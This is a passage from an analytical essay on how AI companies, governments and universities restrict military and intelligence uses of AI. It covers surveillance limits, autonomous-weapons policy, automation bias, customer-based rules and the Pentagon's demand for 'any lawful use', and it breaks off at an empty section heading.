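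### Whether it is arbitrary to protect only residents

If privacy is a human right, foreigners have as much right to it as Americans. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States ratified in 1992, protects everyone from arbitrary interference with their privacy, regardless of citizenship. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told TechRadar that the biggest losers included civilians in conflict zones. A surveillance profile of one of these civilians may lead to a missile strike, which is worse than most of the harms Americans have to fear from being profiled.

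Google's old ban on surveillance that violated international norms avoided this problem because it applied regardless of the target. But nearly all governments practice espionage and agree on few norms about it, so engineers could learn little from the rule about what to refuse, though it protected everyone in theory.

One argument for restricting domestic surveillance more tightly than foreign surveillance is that it harms democratic accountability as well as privacy. Voters can remove a bad government only if they can organize, talk to journalists and support the opposition without fear. A government that has a file on every voter can make that very difficult, whereas spying on people abroad doesn't help it win elections at home.

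I find this persuasive as a reason for an extra rule at home, but it doesn't show that bulk spying abroad is acceptable. The shopkeeper in Lahore can't vote the US government out, so accountability to voters doesn't protect him. A company that cares about privacy for its own sake would also need some limit on foreign work, such as a ban on profiling whole populations without a specific military or intelligence purpose.

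OpenAI's July wording, which protects everyone within a government's jurisdiction, fits the accountability argument better than a rule about U.S. persons. A government can jail or deport a foreign student, and frightening her may silence the citizens she works with. The wording also works for other countries, whereas a rule about U.S. persons would not protect British residents if the customer were the British defense ministry.

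The July wording still has gaps. An occupying army has great power over people who never elected its government, and lawyers could argue for years about whether those people are within its jurisdiction. Allied governments could also spy on each other's residents and swap the results, so each would get files on its own residents while doing only foreign intelligence work.

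## Rules about how much a machine may decide on its own

Anthropic asked the Pentagon for two limits, one on mass domestic surveillance and one on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once switched on. It refuses to supply models for such weapons. OpenAI announced a similar limit. These rules permit weapons, and even killing, as long as a person makes some part of the decision, but the companies and the Pentagon disagree about which part.

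### The steps of an attack

An attack has roughly five steps. A person or machine has to find an object, identify it, select it as a target, authorize the attack, and engage the target, usually by firing at it. Suppose a drone films a shape under some trees. Finding means noticing the shape, and identifying means working out that it is an enemy tank and not a tractor. Selecting means choosing to attack this tank rather than something else in view. An officer then considers whether the strike is lawful and authorizes it. Engaging means firing a missile at the tank.

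The table shows who typically performs each step.

| Step | Decision aid | Supervised weapon | Fully autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Machine suggests, person checks | Machine | Machine |
| Select | Machine suggests, person chooses | Machine | Machine |
| Authorize | Person, for each target | Person, in advance, with a chance to stop the attack | Person, in advance |
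| Engage | Person fires | Machine | Machine |

A person has to activate even a fully autonomous weapon, so some human decision remains at every level of autonomy. The Pentagon also counts supervised weapons as autonomous because they can attack without further human input, even if an operator could stop them.

In practice the steps overlap. Heather Roff, a researcher quoted by the Future of Life Institute, asked whether "select" in the Pentagon's definition means "detect". The Pentagon now defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", which merges two of the steps above.

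One weapon can also fit more than one category. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* notes that C-RAM, a system that defends bases against rockets and mortar shells, can fit several Pentagon definitions depending on its mode. A homing missile that needs no guidance after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its crew follows tactics that make the chosen target probably the only one the missile will detect, so an inspector couldn't classify it by examining the missile alone. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of an agreed meaning a critical gap.

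### Missile defense

Navies have let machines perform nearly all of these steps for decades. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980, can detect an incoming missile by radar, classify it as a threat and fire at it without anyone pressing a trigger. A missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers 25 kilometers in less than 40 seconds, so a crew that had to discuss each one could easily lose the ship.

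Speed is only one reason few people object to Phalanx. The target is a missile with nobody aboard, and little else flies toward a warship so low and so fast. The sea around the ship is mostly empty, and the crew can switch the gun off. A weapon that searches a town for soldiers has none of these advantages, except perhaps the switch. Phalanx therefore shows that a ban on all autonomy would be too broad, but it is little help in deciding whether machines should choose which people to attack.

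### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Pentagon first issued its internal rule on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define which levels are appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguity when it revised the text. Some flexibility makes sense, since a ship's gun and a drone over a city need different amounts of supervision. But an engineer or supplier can't tell from the phrase whether a particular weapon has enough supervision.

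Other parts require the armed forces to test weapons in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input. Operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions on and off. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before the military puts them into use.

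The directive does not ban any weapon, as Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the 2023 revision, told reporters at the time, according to Breaking Defense. It only determines which weapons need an extra review, Lawfare explains. A former official from that office recalled in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon believed autonomous weapons were prohibited, while advocacy groups seemed to imagine killer robots in the building's basement.

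Missile defense is largely exempt from that review. The exemption covers supervised weapons that protect bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at equipment, not people. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. After the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense inferred from a Pentagon statement that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or any that did had received a waiver. Later statements were more ambiguous. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons. Outsiders therefore can't judge how strict the reviewers are.

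The directive also excludes mines, cyber tools and systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion matters most to AI companies, because a program that ranks targets on a screen arguably isn't a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should count software that selects targets and directs drones as an autonomous weapon in its own right. One objection is that such software attacks nothing while an officer approves each strike, but CSIS expects that approval to disappear soon, partly because a strike mission with a single small drone now takes three to six people. The paper is inconsistent about how far this has gone. CSIS writes in one passage that nobody has fielded a drone that handles everything itself, with Russia's V2U the closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

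### The 2026 revision

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House (2026)), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect "the chain of command and operational authorities", but its instructions for the update don't mention human judgment. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked what would protect troops if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment (Gallego (2026)).

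The deadline passed on September 3. As of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide. The Pentagon is also preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programs under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by October 2027. Many of its drones may still have human pilots, but the command gives the Pentagon another reason to settle the rules.

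Congress may write the standard into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that repeats the phrase about appropriate human judgment and explains some of what it requires. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it chose its targets. The draft would forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy, so the senators evidently want autonomous weapons fielded under these conditions.

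### What Anthropic refuses

In February 2026 Amodei called partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current AI models are "not reliable enough" to power them and would endanger troops and civilians. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. The offer suggests that Anthropic had no moral objection to such weapons. However, Amodei also wrote that without proper oversight, autonomous weapons can't be relied on to show the judgment of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today".

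Amodei describes the forbidden weapons as ones that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate selecting and engaging targets. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy's Safeguard* (2026) describes the demand as keeping a human in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike. That summary is looser than Amodei's wording, because a general who only orders the operation is also part of the sequence. Amodei's mention of selection suggests that a human has to choose the target, though "entirely" could be read as allowing a smaller human role.

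Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Since the directive permits autonomous weapons that pass review, "all lawful purposes" would include those weapons if the Pentagon changed its mind.

### Whether OpenAI's terms match its promise

OpenAI summarized its limit in February as "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The contract clause published on the same page is much narrower. It bars the Pentagon from using the models to "independently direct" such weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." If none of these requires human control of a weapon, the clause doesn't prevent a model from directing it.

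The directive is the most relevant policy, and it requires appropriate human judgment but doesn't define the term. The clause cites the directive by date only in the rule that autonomous systems must undergo testing, not in the words about human control. As with surveillance, OpenAI says that looser rules adopted later would not apply. A stricter law could still strengthen the clause, because the contract also requires the Pentagon to follow applicable law. The Senate draft, which would require human supervision, might do this.

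OpenAI's July 2026 principles use a different test. OpenAI will not support systems that select and attack targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". People must make informed decisions about the conditions of use, including the type of target, the area and how long the system may operate, but appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action".

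Suppose a commander sends 50 drones into a valley to destroy any tank of a certain model they find within two hours. The directive classes these drones as autonomous weapons, because a model of tank is too general to count as a target that an operator has selected. Senior officials could still approve them. It is hard to see which policy would then require more human control, so the February clause probably wouldn't stop an OpenAI model from directing the drones. The July principles could also allow this use, after closer scrutiny, because the commander has chosen the type of target, the place and the duration. Anthropic would refuse on any natural reading of its limit, and so would OpenAI if it followed its own headline.

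Neither text therefore amounts to the promise not to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI says it is confident that its models won't power such weapons anyway, partly because it delivers the models only through the cloud, but that is a claim about engineering, not about what the clause forbids. The July principles at least make clear what they permit. They would also be easier to justify than the headline for missile defense, where requiring a human decision on every shot could be fatal.

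### The KAIST boycott

The best-known university dispute over autonomy began in February 2018, when KAIST, a South Korean science and technology university, opened a research center on defense and AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Its planned topics included command systems, navigation for undersea vehicles, and tracking and recognizing objects. In April more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott organized by Toby Walsh, a computer scientist in Sydney. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or collaborate with them until its president promised that the center would not develop autonomous weapons lacking "meaningful human control".

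The president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied almost immediately that KAIST had no intention of building such weapons. He pledged that it would do no research "counter to human dignity", including work on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The researchers ended the boycott within days. The center stayed open, and KAIST kept the partnership and its planned topics.

The threat worked because foreign collaboration is valuable to a research university. It was also easy to satisfy, because Shin's pledge didn't define meaningful control or give outsiders a right to inspect the projects. Hanwha could later put object-tracking software into either a decision aid or a fully autonomous drone. The pledge could stop KAIST from openly designing a killer robot, which KAIST said it wasn't doing, but it gave little guidance to a student working on the tracking software.

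### The United Nations talks

A treaty could supply the definition that these pledges lack. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Many favor banning autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulating the rest. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026. In December 2024 the General Assembly backed further consultations by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed.

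But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a text that all the others support. Its group of experts had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Even a binding protocol would take effect only after enough governments ratified it. No treaty in force expressly requires human control of autonomous weapons, though the general laws of war still apply to them. International law therefore adds little to OpenAI's February clause, which depends on some law requiring such control.

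### Whether a human approver makes a difference

Both companies accept systems in which a machine proposes a target and a person approves it. This is much safer than full autonomy if the person would catch the machine's mistakes, but research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice, gives reason to doubt that they would.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges that were always right in a simple flight simulator. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, its users noticed the problem about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without the aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, users followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

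In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), participants briefly saw a series of aerial images with symbols marking enemies or civilians. They then had to remember whether one of the places was hostile and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot gave a random opinion, and they could change their answer. When the robot disagreed, most changed their minds, and accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50, the level of chance. Participants had good reason to accept advice because they were relying on a fading memory, but an officer looking at a blurred image under time pressure may be in a similar position.

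Knowledge of AI seems to help people avoid relying on it too much. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile and could revise their answer after advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge deferred too much, and the bias leveled off among the most knowledgeable.

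These were mostly civilians in low-stakes tasks. Trained soldiers might do better, but not always. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defense system in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men aboard the jet. The British inquiry found that crews had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

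Requiring an officer's approval therefore makes the line meaningful only if the officer has enough time, some information that didn't come from the same software, and superiors who don't punish a refusal. Time is harder to provide if Maven leaves a small team to do the targeting work of a much larger one. OpenAI acknowledges in its July principles that reviewers may defer to a system or lack the "bandwidth" to assess it, and says it will consider whether their judgment is real. Amodei's statement sets no such test for partially autonomous weapons.

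Armies could test how carefully officers review the targets a system proposes. Airport security software inserts false images of guns into luggage scans to see whether screeners notice. A targeting system could similarly show officers an occasional school labeled as a barracks, in a training exercise or with the weapons disconnected. If officers approved most of the schools, their review would be a weak safeguard. Inspectors could also check the approval rate, whereas a rule that simply requires a human in the loop lets them confirm only that somebody clicked a button.

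### Reliability and responsibility

Anthropic's main argument depends on error rates, so it may stop applying as models improve. A future model might distinguish soldiers from civilians better than a frightened 19-year-old can at night, and the same argument would then support letting the machine decide. A rule based on reliability should specify what evidence would end it, such as a rate of attacks on the wrong target below a set maximum in tests against an enemy who uses decoys. Amodei's statement gives no threshold. The Pentagon might also struggle to produce the evidence, because its latest budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

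Average accuracy isn't a sufficient threshold either, because a thousand copies of one model can all make the same mistake at once, whereas soldiers make different mistakes.

The argument from responsibility doesn't weaken as models improve. If a strike kills a family, somebody should have to explain the decision and, if it was a crime, stand trial, and a machine can't do either. OpenAI's July principles rely on this idea when they require people to keep legal accountability and moral responsibility for the outcome.

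Responsibility doesn't always require a person to choose each target. A commander who sends drones into a valley can be responsible for what they destroy, just as an artillery officer is responsible for shells that land out of sight. It would be less fair to blame the commander for an error nobody could have predicted, though using such an unpredictable weapon may itself be reckless. The argument from responsibility best supports a rule that a named officer must accept responsibility for the weapon and understand it well enough to be fairly blamed for what it does.

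Some opponents of autonomous weapons go further and hold that it violates human dignity for a machine to kill people when no person has considered whether they should die. On this view, a human must select the target, at least when the target is a person. Much ordinary warfare would also be wrong by the same standard, since an artillery crew shelling a trench doesn't consider the people in it one by one.

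Human approval addresses none of these concerns if an officer approves targets too fast to judge them. The software's mistakes get through, and the officer takes the blame for decisions the software effectively made. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons wouldn't prevent this, because a human officially chose every target.

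## Rules about who the customer is

Some rules depend on who the customer is, even when the work is nearly identical. Anthropic's rules may allow an intelligence analyst to use Claude to trace a human-trafficking ring abroad if the analyst's agency has a contract that permits it, but they forbid a city detective from using it to track the same traffickers. Companies and universities apply rules of this kind to different agencies of one government and to foreign armies, contractors and research partners.

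### Anthropic's exceptions for government agencies

Anthropic announced its first exceptions in 2024, when it began offering two Claude models to US intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud. "Carefully selected" agencies could use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as early warning of military action, which might give diplomats time to prevent it. The agencies still had to obey the bans on weapons work, disinformation, censorship and malicious hacking. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in Anthropic's risk scale for models that didn't yet need its stricter safeguards.

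The clause on government contracts in Anthropic's current usage policy is broader. It doesn't list permitted purposes or bans that must stay in place, and it doesn't limit the level of the model. The remaining restrictions and safeguards only have to be adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". The clause covers only government customers, so it doesn't apply to a company that makes missiles for a defense ministry.

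The clause also doesn't require the government to be democratic or allied with the United States, though Anthropic may well consider both. A ministry that Anthropic turned down couldn't show that it had met the conditions, and an employee who disliked a contract couldn't prove a violation. But the open wording lets Anthropic agree to reasonable work that nobody foresaw, such as helping a coast guard track a boat smuggling rifles.

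An AI lab can set different terms for different agencies of the same government. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* reports that Anthropic built a version of Claude called ClaudeGov for the intelligence agencies, while its usage policy restricted domestic surveillance.

### Meta's ban on military use of Llama

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids using the open-weight model for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", in a list of activities that risk death or injury. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the ban.

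In November 2024 Meta made an exception for the United States. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) announced that US agencies, including those working on defense, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril could use Llama. Oracle was using it to summarize aircraft maintenance documents. Scale AI was adapting it to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities, which is much closer to combat. Around the same time, heise online's *Meta's Llama is used for military purposes* covered reports that scientists with ties to the Chinese military had built a chatbot on Llama 2 despite the ban.

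Meta soon extended the exception to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which share intelligence with the United States in the "Five Eyes" partnership. *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and the institutions of NATO and the European Union. The list did not include Ukraine or Poland, but Meta said it would consider more countries "in consultation with the US government".

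The Llama 3 policy contains no exception for any government. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, however, Meta tells government agencies and their partners to email the company if they want to use Llama for something prohibited, and says it considers requests case by case.

In the same FAQ, Meta explains that no customer may use Llama to operate critical infrastructure, even with a government certificate, and gives the example of an electric company managing the grid in Burlington. If the whole list is meant to prevent deaths, it is hard to see why a certified utility may not use Llama to run a power grid while an approved contractor may use it to plan a military operation. Meta must have another reason for the military exception, and Clegg says it is to help the United States and its allies stay ahead of China.

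Meta's newest models have different terms. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released that model in August under the Apache 2.0 license, a standard software license that allows anyone, including any country's army, to use the model for military or civilian purposes. In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a larger model under a new "Muse Model License" with "limited commercial terms". The announcement doesn't mention military use.

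### OpenAI's test for partner governments

OpenAI has published a fuller test than either company. It says in its July 2026 principles that it expects to work with the United States and its allies, but that being an ally "is not enough on its own". Reviewers also consider whether the government is democratic and respects human rights, how strong its laws and oversight are, and what could go wrong with the project. OpenAI concedes that some important US allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". For those allies, strategic interests may count but shouldn't decide the matter alone.

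Passing makes a government eligible for a partnership, but OpenAI can still refuse a particular use, and it may narrow, suspend or end the partnership after "sustained or systemic misalignment". This is better than a fixed list of friendly countries, which doesn't cover what happens when one of them misbehaves. But the principles set no minimum for any factor, so two careful reviewers could disagree about the same ally.

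OpenAI treats the United States separately, as its home jurisdiction, and says this gives it "a practical and civic reason" to work with US institutions. In its principles, OpenAI doesn't explain how the US government measures up on the factors that apply to everyone else, but the limits on use and the power to end a partnership apply to the US government too.

When OpenAI published the principles, it named the governments it was already helping with cyber defense and said it also worked with Britain and EU institutions such as the cybersecurity agency ENISA. All of these are democracies or bodies that democracies set up, so the list doesn't show what OpenAI would do in a harder case.

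### Mistral and European defense

The French developer Mistral serves armed forces openly and presents this partly as a matter of European independence. In February 2025 it partnered with Helsing, a German maker of military software and drones. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement giving its services access to Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure. Mistral has also worked with Singapore's defense ministry, so it doesn't limit itself to European customers.

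Mistral's choice of partners restricts access to its services and custom models more than to its technology as a whole, because it has released many of its models under the Apache license. Even an army that Mistral would never work with can download those models.

### Restrictions by country and by owner

AI companies also refuse customers in certain countries. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China or Russia, and Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers from giving access to people in regions the company doesn't support.

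In September 2025 Anthropic extended this restriction to ownership. It now refuses service to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported countries such as China. Its main reason was that laws there can force a parent company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic reaffirms US defence commitment after cutting off China-linked access* connects the cutoff with Anthropic's support for US defense.

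Read literally, the ownership rule excludes Riot Games, the Los Angeles studio behind *League of Legends*, because the Chinese company Tencent owns it. Anthropic's reason for the rule applies to Riot, since Tencent could in principle ask the studio for whatever it can get from Claude, though few people would think a game studio dangerous. The rule is less convincing near its 50 percent cutoff. A Chinese company that owns 49 percent of a drone maker and appoints its chief engineer may have far more influence than one that owns 51 percent of a studio and leaves it alone.

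Meta has used a different test in licenses that bar companies based in the European Union from using some Llama models that handle images. Meta says it looks at a company's principal place of business, so a company based outside the EU qualifies even if a European company owns it. If Anthropic used that test, it would admit Riot Games and exclude an American company's subsidiary in Shanghai. The test is easy to apply, but it wouldn't address Anthropic's worry about orders from a parent company.

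Meta's terms for customers who use its models over the internet, as ConductAtlas recorded them in August 2026, require compliance with American, European, British and UN sanctions and with export controls. Customers must also vouch that their own end users aren't under sanctions that bar them from the service. But Meta says it doesn't sort traffic by end users' location, and leaves customers to find that out. A small software company can check a billing address, but it will have more trouble discovering that an engineer in Dubai works for a Russian drone factory.

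### Canada's list of research organizations

Universities more often have partners than customers, but they also have to decide whom to work with. MIT reviews projects involving China, Russia or Saudi Arabia case by case, while Canada's federal government uses two lists drawn up in advance.

The Canadian government announced its Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern in January 2024 and began applying it to grants that May. The policy uses two lists. One covers sensitive research areas, including AI, quantum science, robotics and advanced weapons. The other names research organizations that the government considers a risk because of their connections to military or state security bodies. Its first version named 103 organizations: 85 in China, 12 in Iran and 6 in Russia. The federal granting agencies won't fund a project that aims to advance a sensitive technology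 if any researcher working on it is currently affiliated with a listed organization or receives support from one.

A Toronto laboratory seeking a grant to improve drone navigation, for example, would be ineligible if one member held a visiting post at Beihang University in Beijing, which is on the list. That member would have to leave the project or give up the post before the laboratory could get the grant. Past affiliations don't disqualify anyone. The policy wouldn't apply if the laboratory only wanted to count caribou with an ordinary drone, because that wouldn't advance the technology.

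This rule is unusually enforceable because researchers sign a statement about their affiliations, officials can compare it with a public list, and the agency that decides also controls the funding. The rule is also narrow. It doesn't cover company-funded research, and a Chinese ministry could move sensitive work to an institute that isn't on the list.

The policy is coherent only if its purpose is to protect Canada. Its list leaves out MIT, which runs Lincoln Laboratory for the Pentagon, because Canada doesn't expect the US military to use Canadian research against Canadians. A policy against all military connections would have to include MIT. Canada's reasoning is sensible for a government, but it doesn't support a researcher's objection to all weapons work.

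### European universities and Israel

Several European universities have ended ties with Israeli institutions because of the war in Gaza. In May 2024 Ghent University in Belgium decided to end institutional cooperation with all Israeli universities and research institutes, after its human-rights committee reviewed their links with the government and the armed forces. In June 2025 the board of Trinity College Dublin decided to make no new research agreements involving Israeli institutions and to let its existing student exchanges expire.

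Others have kept their ties, and the German Rectors' Conference has opposed boycotts of Israeli universities. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed a narrower measure, excluding Israeli companies from the part of Horizon Europe that funds start-ups. It cited technologies with possible dual use, such as drones and cybersecurity. The proposal did not get the majority it needed from member states that summer.

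A ban on a whole country's universities is too broad if its purpose is to avoid helping an army. It stops joint projects on Byzantine coins as well as those on image recognition, and it cuts off academics who oppose the war, including many at Israeli universities. Canada's combination of named organizations and sensitive subjects would suit that purpose better.

The broad ban makes more sense as pressure on a state or as a refusal to treat its institutions as normal partners. Many European universities imposed similar bans on Russian state institutions in 2022. A university that acts for this reason should explain which wars and abuses are grave enough to justify a ban. Otherwise, it will end up responding to whichever conflict its students follow most closely. Ghent has a committee examine partners, which gives some protection against this, provided the committee looks as hard at partners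 nobody is protesting about.

### Four reasons to treat customers differently

One justification for these rules is democratic accountability. OpenAI argues that decisions about force and privacy belong to governments that answer to the public. If voters, courts and legislators can find and punish misuse, a software company doesn't have to. This argument is weaker for secret programs, which voters can't judge, and for harm to foreigners, who have no vote.

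Meta's rule depends more on whether a country is an ally. Democracies that defend one another are safer if all of them have good tools, and a supplier that arms none of them may let less scrupulous countries take the lead. But an alliance is an agreement about outside enemies, so it isn't evidence of how a government treats its own journalists.

Anthropic's clause mentions a customer's "legal authorities", which suggests a third reason to treat governments differently from private customers. Soldiers may lawfully shoot at enemy soldiers in a war, but a mining company's guards may not shoot at trespassers, so a supplier can reasonably give an army help that it refuses the company. Legal authority is a poor basis for choosing among governments, because nearly all of them can authorize what they want to do.

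A customer's record is the most direct evidence of what it will do next. Microsoft relied on a customer's record in 2025 when it cut off services to an Israeli military unit. Because a record can improve, this test also gives customers a reason to behave well. But abuse shows up in the record only after someone has suffered it, and armies rarely publish their mistakes.

### An ally that jails the opposition

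Turkey belongs to NATO and holds competitive elections, but in March 2025 it jailed Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and the president's main rival. In a hypothetical case, its government wants two products, one that warns of incoming missiles and one that searches social media for people likely to join protests.

A rule based on alliance permits supplying Turkey with both the protest software and the missile warning. A rule based on legality probably does too, if a Turkish court or ministry has approved the searches. The result under a rule based on accountability is unclear, because Turks can vote but the government has jailed the man many of them wanted to vote for. The country's record is a strong reason to refuse the protest software but a weak reason to refuse the missile warning, which protects the people of Ankara whoever governs them.

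A rule that only sorts customers into acceptable and unacceptable therefore gets either the protest software or the Turkish missile warning system wrong. OpenAI's test can distinguish between them because it includes the risks of the particular deployment. Meta's announcements include NATO as an institution but don't name Turkey as an eligible country. That rules out using Llama for the protest software, at least on paper, but also for the missile warning system.

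### A government that changes after an election

Anthropic wrote its first exceptions while Joe Biden was president, and seven months later the agencies they covered answered to Donald Trump. Americans disagree about which president they would trust with a powerful model, but a rule that names the United States applies the same way under both.

Up to a point, a supplier should keep serving an elected government it disagrees with. If it dropped its government after every disappointing election, it would be putting its own politics above the voters'. But an elected government may remove the checks that made it a suitable customer, for instance by dismissing the judges who approve wiretaps. A contract could name those checks in advance and let the supplier suspend surveillance work if courts stopped reviewing warrants or the legislature lost access to the records. It is easier to settle whether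 a specific event has happened than whether a government has changed character. OpenAI's phrase "sustained or systemic misalignment" leaves more room for delay, which a company with a large contract will be tempted to use.

These rules don't work for a model that the customer already has. Kaplan presents it as an advantage that governments can download Llama, train it on their own secret data and run it without an outside supplier. A government that turned on its opponents could still do this even if Meta withdrew permission, because Meta could not take back the downloaded model.

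### A contractor that serves several states

More than 60 countries, including Saudi Arabia, fly the C-130 transport plane, and software much like Oracle's tool for maintenance documents would help mechanics in all of them. Meta's announced exceptions cover Oracle's work for the US Air Force but not a sale to Saudi Arabia, although the aircraft and many of the manuals are the same.

A contractor has no voters and belongs to no alliance, so the reasons for trusting its customers don't apply to it. A lab or university that trusts the US Air Force or the German army should therefore approve a specific project and end user rather than Oracle or Helsing as a company. Arms export controls already work this way. Before allowing a sale, governments often require an end-user certificate promising that the buyer won't pass the weapons on without consent.

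Certificates don't stop the contractor from learning. Engineers who spend a year teaching a model to plan American operations will be better at doing the same for any other customer, and no contract can make them forget what they learned. A supplier worried about this would have to choose its contractors partly by who their other customers are.

### Whether such rules are only national loyalty

A critic could say that these rules are patriotism presented as ethics. American companies conclude that it is ethical to work for the American military, the French company concludes the same about France's, and a Chinese developer would presumably conclude the same about China's. The critic could cite Meta, since Clegg wrote that it wanted to support America's security "as an American company", and Kaplan left the choice of further countries partly to consultation with Washington. Uruguay isn't on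 Meta's list, though it is one of the most democratic countries in the world. Meta calls its approach step by step, so it may add Uruguay later, but it clearly didn't choose the order by how accountable governments are to voters.

Companies in different countries can follow the same principle and still have different customers. If the principle is to help governments that courts and voters can restrain, then Mistral may help France and OpenAI may help the United States, but a Chinese developer can't use it to justify helping its own army. Companies may also be better able to judge their home government, because they know its laws and can use its courts. This justifies starting at home, though doing so also gives that government more ways to pressure them.

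A company could also openly defend loyalty to its own country. Most people think they owe more to their own country than to others, and an engineer needn't be ashamed of wanting to protect her neighbors. But anyone can make this argument, including an engineer in Shenzhen who works for the People's Liberation Army. A company that relies on it can't also claim that its Chinese competitors are doing something worse.

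One test of whether a company acts on principle or loyalty is whether it would ever refuse its own government something it would allow a better-behaved foreign one. OpenAI's principles permit such a refusal, but OpenAI has not publicly applied them in this way. Meta's announcements about Llama contain no condition that the United States could fail to meet. Anthropic has refused the Pentagon two uses that it considered dangerous, despite considerable harm to itself, so loyalty can't be its only motive. However, its limit on surveillance protects Americans but not, for example, Canadians.

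## The demand for any lawful use, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

All the rules described so far let a company or university refuse some work that the law allows. The Pentagon wants AI companies to give up that power. Its preferred contract term, "any lawful use", lets the government use a model for whatever the law permits. A company can still decline to sell, but once it has sold on these terms, its usage policy no longer limits what the government does with the model.

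The rule is appealing because it is simple. An analyst who switches from Gemini to Grok works under the same limits, and nobody has to compare eight companies' definitions of surveillance during a war.

### The January 2026 memo

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "any lawful use" official policy in an AI strategy memo on January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", he wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to add the "any lawful use" language to all of the department's AI service contracts, whether for a chatbot that handles personnel files or a program that plans strikes.

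Hegseth also wanted soldiers to have new models within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", in which a model doesn't reliably do what people intend.

The memo doesn't specify who decides whether a use is lawful. In practice the Pentagon's own lawyers decide first, often about secret programs, and their decision may never reach a court.

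### What other companies accepted

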